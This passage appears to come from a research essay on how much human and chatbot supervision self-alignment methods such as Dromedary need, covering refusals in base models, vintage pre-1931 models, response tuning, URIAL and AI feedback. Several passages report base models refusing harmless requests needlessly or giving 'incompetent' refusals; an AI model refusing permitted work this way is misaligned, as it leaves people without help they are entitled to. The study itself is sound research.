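
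That last argument works only for comparisons that use the same base model. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a method needs little human judgement, because the base model has already learned a great deal of it from people who answered questions and voted on the replies. A method that needs six exemplars with Olmo 3 might also need many more with LLaMA, in which case the number six would depend as much on Ai2's choice of midtraining data as on the method.

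It is reasonable to count text as supervision if somebody selected it to teach a model how to respond, or if an assistant produced it. Forum posts don't meet that definition. They teach a model to explain how to prune a rose or fix a printer, but people on forums don't explain that they lack real-time information, and few of them decline a request politely and then offer an alternative. If the base model has seen only human text, a self-alignment method still has to supply those habits. Olmo 3, however, had trained on more than a million documents of assistant data before anyone wrote principles for it.

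## How base models behave before assistant training

The dates of a base model's training text show what it could have learned from chatbots. Researchers can check what it actually learned by giving it requests before any assistant training and reading its replies. If the model already declines harmful requests, a self-alignment method adds less than its results suggest.

### Refusals from untrained models

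In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested the common assumption among researchers that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests from a public test set to each of three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, a smaller version of the model behind Dromedary. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and also read answers as a check.

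The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

The 48% is a rough figure. For one model and 100 requests, the standard error of a rate near one half is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}$, or five percentage points. The wording of the prompt can matter more than that, and Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates because small edits can change a base model's output a lot. Their count also misses refusals that start differently, and it would include an answer like "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which has nothing to do with harm.

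A base model needs some sign that a reply should come next. Qwen's base model worked with the special markers used by its chat version, which surprised the researchers. Its training data probably included conversations in a similar format, since Alibaba added instruction data to the pretraining of its early Qwen models. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed its markers slightly. LLaMA 1 received only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". The researchers left out the description of a helpful and polite AI assistant that normally introduces prompts for its chat version, Vicuna, so that it wouldn't influence the base model's replies.

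In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions relied on the same internal mechanism when they refused, so chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The match between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna was much less clear.

LLaMA 1 is the control for chatbot text because Meta collected its web pages before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, roughly the average for all three models. Qwen and Gemma often sounded like chatbots when they refused, while LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be short and blunt where Vicuna's were long and moralising. In further tests, some of LLaMA 1's refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out.

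LLaMA, the base of Dromedary, could probably decline some harmful requests before anyone wrote a principle for it. LLaMA-2, the base of Dromedary-2, probably could too, because Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in its 7B version, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge in a later note. The Dromedary exemplars mostly added ChatGPT's way of refusing, though LLaMA's own incompetent refusals may have contributed to Dromedary's odd reply to the would-be shoplifter.

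### Five explanations for the refusals

Some readers of the study doubted that Qwen and Gemma were really base models, and one suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. One of the researchers then tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. With only the labels for user and assistant, the model refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the researcher added Vicuna's introduction, it refused all of them.

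That two-sentence introduction describes a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". It doesn't mention refusing. The jump from 13% to 100% shows that a few words can strongly change a base model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Pythia recognises harm, because many of the refusals were of the incompetent kind. The researcher also gave no figure for harmless requests with the same introduction, so the model might refuse those too.

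Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't fully explain why base models refuse, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia refused without it, but it may well explain the style of some refusals. The two models that refused like chatbots were the two trained after ChatGPT's release. However, the main study had only three models, so any other difference between the old and new models could explain this equally well.

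Filtering is one such difference. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could raise the share of refusals without adding any. Suppose a corpus contains 100 exchanges in which someone asks for something harmful, and the other person refuses in 10 and helps in 90. If a filter deletes 80 of the exchanges with help, refusals make up half of what is left. A real filter would delete some refusals too, because they appear on the same kinds of page. Filtering is a poor explanation for Pythia's refusals. One commenter searched the Pile for similar refusals and found none, and didn't think the Pile's filtering would have produced them.

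Developers can also add refusals to a corpus on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. A language model wrote these dialogues, so a base model trained on them has already had a kind of assistant training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a related method, which adds passages of reflection about safety to the pretraining text. On a test meant to elicit harmful completions, an ordinary base model failed 9.89% of the time before any fine-tuning, compared with 2.92% for a model trained with the reflections and 1.01% for a second version. The corpus can therefore change a base model's behavior considerably, although these results don't show that it did so for Qwen or Gemma.

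LLaMA 1 may have been so blunt because it was less capable than newer models. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility because LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since the Qwen model produced chatbot-like refusals with only half a billion parameters, compared with LLaMA 1's seven billion. But newer models also train on more and better text, so a small new model can be more capable than its size suggests.

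*The wording of the prompt* clearly matters, as the Pythia results show, but it works by drawing on something the model has already learned. At least in the older models, the remaining candidate is *a general idea of an assistant* taken from human writing. Assistants in novels, office emails and advice columns are mostly decent people who sometimes decline to do things. One commenter on the study guessed that a base model would expect far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". It would be easy to test this by swapping the two labels and counting refusals.

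These explanations can all be partly true. The older models are good evidence that human text is enough to produce a crude tendency to refuse. The evidence that chatbot text made refusals more fluent in newer models is suggestive at best.

### The assistant character in base models

Later research considered the assistant as a whole, not only its refusals. Anthropic proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that assistant training then brings out and refines one of them. If so, a few examples might be enough because they only have to select a character the model can already play, though it also matters where that character came from.

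The most detailed evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had finished chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role $k$ they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, to get a vector $\bar h_k$. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self. The difference

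$$a=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar h_k$$

is a direction that points from the average role towards the assistant.

Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along $a$ while the models continued openings such as "My job is to". The models wrote more often about supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often about religious callings. After "I would describe myself as", they more often chose words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". The researchers conclude that the assistant is built mainly on helpful human characters, and that its identity as an AI comes later, in assistant training.

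It is striking that human helpers came out so strongly, since both base models date from 2024, when plenty of chatbot text was available. The openings may have encouraged this, though, because "My job is to" is more natural from a person than from a chatbot. The direction $a$ also came from the finished chat models, so the experiment shows that the base models have something that matches it, but not that they would act like an assistant without being pushed.

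A related result has the same limitation. The main dimensions along which roles differ were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, but the researchers measured this by having the base model read answers that the chat version had written. The base model could evidently tell the characters apart, which is easier than acting as one of them for a whole conversation.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) further supports the idea that the assistant has human origins. In its experiments, the assistant showed some of the traits and behaviour of human characters after the model was fine-tuned on stories about them. This would be surprising if the assistant were a separate AI character learned only from chatbot transcripts.

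A base model doesn't adopt a character by default, even one it has learned well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to put the desired character into pretraining from the start. A generator following a constitution writes short first-person moral reflections, which go into ordinary documents after a special marker for the assistant. Later training still attaches the assistant to that character, a step the paper calls "persona binding". In Dromedary, this binding came from the exemplars and the fine-tuning on the resulting answers.

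Base models seem to lack some traits of the finished assistant. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless or harmful task, then stops just before the result. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, while the finished model puts substantially more probability on the side that leads to the harmless task. In Olmo 3, this bias first appears when the Instruct version trains on preference data, and it never appears in the Think version.

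Olmo 3's base model was trained on plenty of assistant data and still lacked this bias. Preference training therefore added a bias that training on conversations had not. But the test measures how the model predicts a *user's* text, where the correct prediction is that the coin is fair. A base model could show no bias on this test and still favor harmless tasks when writing as the assistant.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also reports that assistant-trained models can recognise when they are producing the text in front of them, and some can identify their own past writing, while base models can do neither. These abilities have little to do with politeness or refusals, so a self-alignment method could do without them. But their absence in base models is evidence against the idea that the whole assistant is already present before assistant training.

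### Models trained only on old text

Even LLaMA 1's training data included millions of web pages on which people helped each other, and some text about AI assistants. Developers train *vintage* language models only on text from before a chosen historical date, which excludes both. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several of these models, including TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and talkie, which is among the largest.

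*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931. A few later documents slipped through, so talkie can produce some facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, but this is far from training on ChatGPT's output.

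The team wanted a conversation partner without modern expectations of "what a chat assistant ought to be like". They started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, whose regular layout makes it possible to turn passages into requests and answers. Because the base model and the examples both predate chatbots, the test is almost free of chatbot influence.

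Training on old manuals was not enough for the team's purposes, so they next had talkie answer new prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and trained it on preferences from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The initial 2.0 suggests that the manuals had taught talkie to follow instructions only roughly, though some of the rise may reflect Claude's preferences, since Claude both guided the training and gave the ratings. Finally, the team fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

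Levine and colleagues introduce talkie as a conversation partner made "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". The claim holds for existing collections of such data, but the last training stage used new transcripts in which one party was a modern chatbot. They disclose this later and say that AI feedback "inevitably" makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier, smaller version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles". They hope vintage base models can do the judging in future.

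Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep modern text out of the answers. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Each training answer comes from a period document and may contain only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Some of the sample conversations come from catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates.

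Modern models still helped select the answers and write the requests. A model judge ranked the candidate answers, and Claude Opus wrote requests to fit the best 1,000, which people then reviewed. The team trained TypewriterLM on these pairs to write requests for other answers, much as in instruction backtranslation. Another model judge filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Source of training answers | What modern models supplied |
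|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Old reference books, then talkie's own answers and chats with Claude | Preferences and one side of the chats |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Documents from before 1913 | The first 1,000 requests and the filtering |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | A modern language model | The answers |

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900 on 376 requests that a model of the period could plausibly answer, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons when trained on about 1,000 examples and 42.0% when trained on the larger set. The first figure is close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. On a separate test of following precise instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. So answers written before 1914 can produce an assistant about as good as one taught by a modern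 model. The comparison favors the old answers, however, because TypewriterLM is more than twice the size of GPT-1900 and its base model did better on general benchmarks. On the other hand, GPT-4o-mini may be biased toward modern-sounding answers, which would favor GPT-1900.

The same researchers asked the models about historical events from before their cutoffs. The talkie base model gave the right year and some further correct detail for 2.9% of events, and the finished talkie did so for 34.5%. For TypewriterLM, the larger training set raised the figure from 0.9% to 6.2%. Most of talkie's gain must be in the ability to answer questions, since its final training was not designed to teach history, so vintage base models evidently contain much more historical knowledge than their answers to direct questions show.

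These projects focused on conversation and historical accuracy. Both teams warn that their models can produce offensive text, and Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to later releases. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without chatbot text or a modern teacher.

The talkie team has already built most of what a better test would need. They trained a "modern twin" of their model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, which contains some chatbot text. The test could give both base models the 100 harmful requests under the same short prompt. A difference in their responses could still come from any text written since 1930, including internet forums. Isolating the effect of chatbot text would require a third matched model, trained on web pages from before ChatGPT's release.

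## Training experiments that remove or swap one source of supervision

Researchers find out which inputs a self-alignment method needs by training versions of a model that differ in one input and comparing the results. Tests of untrained models can't show this. If a version does just as well without an input, the input may have taught nothing useful, in which case any team could leave it out. The base model may instead have learned the same thing in pretraining, in which case leaving the input out works only with base models that have also learned it.

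The second explanation fits the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after fine-tuning a large base model on LIMA, their set of about 1,000 requests and answers, with surprisingly good results. According to the hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its abilities from pretraining, and assistant training mainly teaches it how to use them in a conversation. If so, a method can work with few annotations mostly because the base model already has the abilities it needs.

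An early experiment showed that scores can improve greatly with very little training. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) trained a small model on hundreds of language tasks, cutting each task description down to the list of permitted answers, or removing it entirely if the task had no such list. On new tasks, the model did almost as well as one trained with full descriptions. With one training example per task, accuracy on classification tasks rose from 12.78% to 43%, but choosing at random from the permitted answers gives 42.6%, so the model had mostly learned to give an answer of the right kind. Open-ended requests have no list of permitted answers, so later experiments with assistants are more relevant to self-alignment.

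### Training on answers without requests

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two base models on the 1,030 answers in LIMA with the requests deleted. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for a request $x$ and an answer $y$. This method, *response tuning*, replaces $x$ with an empty user turn $\varnothing$ and minimises $-\log p(y\mid\varnothing)$. The models receive requests only at test time.

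They compared each model with the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way. A language model picked the better answer, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The table also includes their other experiments.

| Training | Llama-2-7B's win rate | OLMo-7B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
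| School mathematics problems and solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poem titles and poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Descriptions of short programs and their code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Names of dishes and recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess players' ratings and their games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| None, but with three hand-written rules | 24.4% | Not reported |

Response tuning closed most of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues tested two ways information about requests could still have reached the models. The labels "user" and "assistant" might have been a cue about what to do, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2's win rate only to 41.8%. Some answers also begin by restating the request. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such answers, and OLMo's win rate stayed about the same, at 43.3%.

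The base models must therefore have known already which answers go with which requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly by taking two unrelated pairs, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, and checking whether

$$p(y\mid x) > p(y'\mid x).$$

A model passes the test if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to a different request. Llama-2 passed 80.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.4% after, while OLMo passed 74.5% before and 74.3% after. Guessing would give 50%. The test may understate the models' ability, because a long answer has a low probability whatever the request.

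A model can pass this test and still be a useless assistant. Suppose somebody asks for a tiramisu recipe. A base model might give the recipe a probability of $10^{-60}$, a biography of Napoleon $10^{-90}$, and a list of further recipe requests $10^{-20}$. It ranks the two answers correctly but writes the list. Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of how response tuning helps:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

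Training on answers alone raises $p(y)$ for text that looks like an assistant's answer. The fraction measures how well the request and the answer fit together, which the model learned in pretraining. If training leaves the fraction roughly unchanged, the recipe becomes more likely than the list, while the biography remains much less likely.

The two base models help narrow down where this knowledge came from. Hewitt and colleagues had no assurance that Llama-2's pretraining data was free of intentionally added instruction data, so they included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added any. OLMo's developers could still have scraped some chatbot answers by accident, but Llama-2's pretraining data ends before ChatGPT's release. Each model is therefore unlikely to have learned from one of these two sources, and their results are almost the same. Ordinary human text, such as forum threads,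 is probably enough to teach a model how answers relate to requests.

A team still needs requests, even if it deletes them before training. Every answer in LIMA was originally a reply to a request, so the deleted requests had already determined the topics and the kinds of answer. In self-alignment, the base model also needs requests before it can write any answers. The experiment shows that the model doesn't have to see requests and answers together in training, because it can already match them.

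### Refusals learned from answers alone

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) describe a similar experiment, run at the same time, that trained four newer base models on three sets of answers without the requests. People judged 90% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B acceptable, and 84% of those from Gemma 2 2B. Leaving out the requests mattered more when a user set several conditions at once. In a test of this, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the separate requirements after training on answers alone, 77% after training on request-answer pairs, and 36% without either kind of training.

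An and colleagues also tested refusals, which are harder because the model must work out which requests to refuse. They mixed refusals, again without the requests, into 1,000 ordinary answers. The table shows how often three of the models then refused unsafe requests, averaged over four tests. The ordinary answers in these runs came from a version of the Alpaca dataset with answers by GPT-4.

| Base model | No refusals added, answers alone | 500 refusals added, answers alone | 500 refusals added, with requests |
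|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% |

An and colleagues conclude that models trained on answers alone refuse almost as often as models trained on pairs, but in their table this is true only of Gemma 2 9B, and the other two models fall well short. The result also depends on which ordinary answers are in the training mixture. When those answers came from LIMA instead, Llama 3.1 refused 85% of unsafe requests after training on answers alone and 77% after training on pairs.

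The refusals supply some of the missing information. For example, one mentions violence "towards animals or any living beings", so a reader can guess what the user wanted. To connect that description with a new request, the model must already have some idea of what counts as violence. It seems to get that idea from pretraining, and it learns from the refusals to decline such requests.

This experiment removed the requests but kept an assistant's refusal wording. The sample refusals in the paper contain "as an AI language model", the stock ChatGPT phrase that also appears in Dromedary's exemplars.

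### Training on poems, and three rules

LIMA's answers cover many subjects, so response tuning still shows a model what good answers look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues also removed this breadth by training on a single narrow task. One dataset contained 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem with that title.

The poetry-trained Llama-2 won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests. When asked how US states got their names, it answered in prose. The models kept to their training format mainly when a request resembled the training data, and showed only traces of it on other requests. The mathematics-trained model tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data did, and the recipe-trained model began its explanation of the state names with a hyphen. Dromedary's habit of opening with "Here is what I know about" looks like the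 same kind of trace.

The model trained on chess games was the exception, responding to almost every prompt with more chess. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this partly to how predictable the opening moves are. A narrow dataset therefore works only if the model can still use its other abilities after training on it.

They then tried leaving out training altogether. In the last experiment, three rules adjust the probability of each possible next token $w$ as the base model writes. If $h$ is the text so far and $p_0$ is the base model, the new distribution is

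$$p(w\mid h)\;\propto\;p_0(w\mid h)\,e^{r(w,h)},$$

where $r(w,h)$ is the sum of the scores that the rules give to $w$.

- The first rule makes it steadily more likely that the answer will end. After 100 tokens, it multiplies the weight of the end marker by about 400.
- The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It cuts the weight of "I" to about 1/150, because base models used that word to refuse for no good reason, and raises the weights of list markers, headings and the exclamation mark.
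- The third cuts the weight of any token already in the answer to about a fifth, which discourages repetition.

With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on poems. Its answers were still often poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three unselected examples and say only one is really a good answer.

The rules contain human judgement, even though they use no annotations. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted them by hand on 56 requests, some of which GPT-4 had written. Someone also had to notice that base models ramble, repeat themselves and refuse needlessly, and to decide that assistants use bullet points. That knowledge fits into a few dozen lines of code because the base model supplies the rest of the behaviour.

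Both experiments show that a model can reach basic competence without a broad set of annotated answers. LIMA's answers still helped, since even without the requests they gave a much higher win rate than either poems or rules.

### The number, choice and wording of exemplars

Researchers can test exemplars without training a model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced URIAL, which uses a fixed prompt containing rules and three exemplars to make a base model act as an assistant.

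"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" introduced the prompting method URIAL after comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. At each position in the chat model's answers, the researchers checked what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The biggest differences were in words that set the tone or introduce a refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

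This is strong evidence that the chat model's factual knowledge came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that assistant training changed little, because the base model was always given the chat model's previous words. After "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model will predict that an answer follows. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding and correcting the other 5% could still be very difficult.

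Lin and colleagues compared several prompts for the base model on 1,000 requests, with OpenAI's models giving scores from 1 to 5.

| Llama-2-7B with | Average score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A template without exemplars | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Plainly written exemplars | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Exemplars retrieved to suit each request | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| URIAL, three exemplars | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight exemplars | 4.37 | 4.97 |
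| Conventional assistant training (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 4.47 | 5.00 |

The number of exemplars made little difference to the average score, though adding more, including another on safety, improved Llama-2-7B's safety score. The much larger Llama-2-70B averaged 4.62 with a single exemplar, about renewable energy. The choice of exemplars also seems to matter little, since Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with the original three and 4.64 with three different ones.

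Wording mattered much more. The answers in URIAL's exemplars open by engaging with the question, continue with a detailed numbered list and close with a friendly summary. Lin and colleagues chose this style after observing that people prefer the way ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer, which they thought probably reflected the human feedback used to train those models. They took the rules from the prompt for Llama-2-chat, which was also trained on human preferences. URIAL therefore replaces training with a very short description of what other companies' training produced. The base model could already write in this style, but the information that people wanted it had to come from elsewhere.

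*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models and found it less impressive. Llama-2-70B with URIAL almost matched its chat version on MT-Bench (7.11 against 7.20 out of 10). But Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 with URIAL and 7.86 with Meta's full assistant training, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the finished model. Much of the difference came from follow-up questions, which URIAL's examples don't demonstrate.

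Part of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings, which are not usually listed as supervision. Its code always picks the most probable next token and penalises repetition, much like Hewitt and colleagues' third rule. With those settings and no exemplars, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question of each conversation, compared with 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. The official assistant version barely depended on the settings, so one benefit of conventional training is that the model still behaves well when the next token is chosen more randomly.

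Zhao and colleagues then changed the exemplars in two sets, the three from URIAL and a larger set of six. The table shows the resulting scores for the first question.

| Contents of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, three exemplars | Llama 3.1 8B, six exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Requests only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next request | 5.69 | 2.13 |
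| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

Three exemplars with only the answers worked almost as well as complete exemplars, which agrees with the experiments on response tuning. With six exemplars, including the requests clearly helped. Mismatched pairs were worse than no exemplars, so the model does learn from the pairing when it is shown one, though its default without one is already good.

Removing URIAL's written rules hardly changed the MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench doesn't test safety, so this result doesn't show that Dromedary's principles were unnecessary too. In the earlier experiment, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with the rules and the single exemplar about energy, compared with 1.50 for a template with neither. That exemplar contains no refusal, so the rules may well account for some of the difference.

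Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 random exemplars from a high-quality dataset, while carefully selected exemplars reached the same scores with fewer. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth exemplar, had GPT-4 Turbo score the resulting answers on MT-Bench, and kept the best. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Counting only the four exemplars in the final prompt would miss this grading by a proprietary model. On a second benchmark, the same fourth exemplar helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse, so some of the gain was specific to MT-Bench.

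Given these experiments, it is unsurprising that the Dromedary papers used few exemplars. But the experiments don't show that the exemplars' style is unimportant, because URIAL's answers imitate ChatGPT, and Zhao and colleagues drew their exemplars from a dataset that GPT-4 Turbo helped to create. A better test of style would use equally careful exemplars written by people with a different idea of how an assistant should talk.

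### Human-written and model-generated requests

Dromedary's base model wrote most of the requests used to train it, while Dromedary-2 used mainly requests from people. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest comparison of such prompt pools. Its own method gives a fully trained assistant, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The assistant continues the text with a plausible request and then answers it.

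They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on their data and on several public datasets, then measured how often a GPT judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length.

| Dataset | Conversations | Author of requests | Author of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, new version | 100,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.2% |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 8.3% |
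| ShareGPT | 112,000 | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 9.7% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 users | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 14.6% |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 300,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.0% |

The datasets with human requests did better than two of the synthetic ones and worse than the third, so a request's usefulness doesn't depend on having a human author. But most of these comparisons change who wrote the answers as well as who wrote the requests. The most informative comparison is between the new Self-Instruct data and Magpie-Air, because the same assistant produced both. The requests seem to matter a great deal there, although Magpie-Air is three times as large and the two methods may also elicit answers differently.

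The model trained on Magpie-Air almost matched its teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 22.9%. This looks like distillation that worked unusually well because the requests were representative of what the teacher had learned to do.

Magpie's subtitle describes the method as synthesis "from scratch", but the assistant that writes the requests had already been trained on more than 10 million examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models keep an implicit memory of the requests in their training data, even if their developers never trained them to predict requests. Magpie would then be recovering the pattern of old requests instead of collecting new ones. The topics of the generated requests fit this explanation because they are similar to what real users want. Over half are requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice and planning.

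A team that starts with only a base model can't generate user requests in the same way, because the model hasn't been trained on them. Dromedary's seeds had to indicate what users might ask. Magpie shows that no further human requests are needed once an assistant has been trained on enough of them, but it isn't evidence that the first assistant could have been trained without them.

Xu and colleagues estimate that under 1% of the generated Magpie data contains potentially harmful content. This makes the data safer to publish but gives a model few examples of refusals to learn from. Models trained on the data were also worse at mathematics than the official assistant. The team generated extra mathematics problems, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

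### A stronger teacher instead of feedback

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used the same set of about 46,000 ShareGPT requests to compare sources of answers fairly. They wanted to know why assistants often improve when a strong model compares their answers, a method that many developers had adopted as a cheap replacement for human rankings.

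A proprietary model can serve as a *teacher*, which writes answers for the new assistant to imitate, or as a *critic*, which chooses the better of two answers. Many developers at the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher because it had written the answers in popular datasets, and they used the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. When the assistant improved after training on the critic's choices, they credited the feedback.

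Sharma and colleagues separated the two parts by comparing the following kinds of training on several base models.

1. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests.
2. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then learn from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
3. Imitate GPT-4's answers to all the requests.
4. Imitate GPT-4's answers to 10% of the requests, then learn from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.

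The second kind beat the first, often by more than 10 percentage points in win rate. This improvement is the usual evidence for AI feedback. But the third kind matched or beat the second for every base model tested, and the fourth was little or no better than the third. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and critic.

So the feedback had mainly made up for a weak teacher. The assistant learned GPT-4's standard for a good answer from GPT-4's preferences in the second kind of training and from GPT-4's own answers in the third. Once it had learned from those answers, the preferences added little. This result is more striking because the test favoured feedback, since the critic also served as the judge, with the same instructions.

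Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer is better than about 80% of them, and the student's is better than about 40%. Learning from preferences turns the student's distribution $\pi_s$ into

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_s(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $r(a)$ is the learned reward for answer $a$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the student move further from its starting point. If the student almost never gives an excellent answer, $\pi_s(a)$ is close to zero and the answer stays rare. The critic also seldom sees such an answer, so the learned reward for it is unreliable. Imitating the teacher avoids both problems. The toy problem only partly matches the main experiments, however, because there one answer in each pair came from the teacher.

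The base model also affected how much feedback helped. Llama 7B gained little, and the researchers wondered whether its own answers were too poor for the critic's feedback to be useful. To test this, they trained Llama on preferences between Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on preferences between Llama's. Llama's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, while Mistral's fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. How much each model could learn from feedback depended more on its pretraining than on which model produced the answers.

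This experiment shows that one form of supervision can replace the other when both come from the same proprietary model, not that either form is unnecessary. A paper could truthfully report that it used no preference data even though its model learned, through GPT-4's answers, most of what GPT-4's preferences would have taught. The reverse is also possible, so counting answers and preferences separately can make two methods look very different when they depend on GPT-4 to a similar degree.

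Sharma and colleagues point out that the result doesn't carry over directly to human feedback. People often recognise a better answer than they would bother to write, so human preferences can add something that human-written answers lack. The result also applies only partly to Dromedary-2, which had no stronger model as its critic. The human preferences behind its reward model may have been the stronger source of supervision.

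### Removing Dromedary's inputs one at a time

None of these experiments reran Dromedary's training, called Self-Align, with one input removed at a time. Judging by their results, fewer exemplars, or different ones in the same style, would probably have produced a similar assistant. Plain exemplars would probably have produced a noticeably worse one, as judged by GPT-4. The effect of removing the 16 principles is harder to predict, because written rules seemed to affect helpfulness and safety differently in the tests.

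Removing one input at a time could also be misleading. Dromedary's principle about admitting ignorance and its exemplar about the US president encourage much the same behavior. If a team removed only one of them, the other might be enough to produce that behavior, so each would look unnecessary when tested alone. The team would have to remove both together to detect this.

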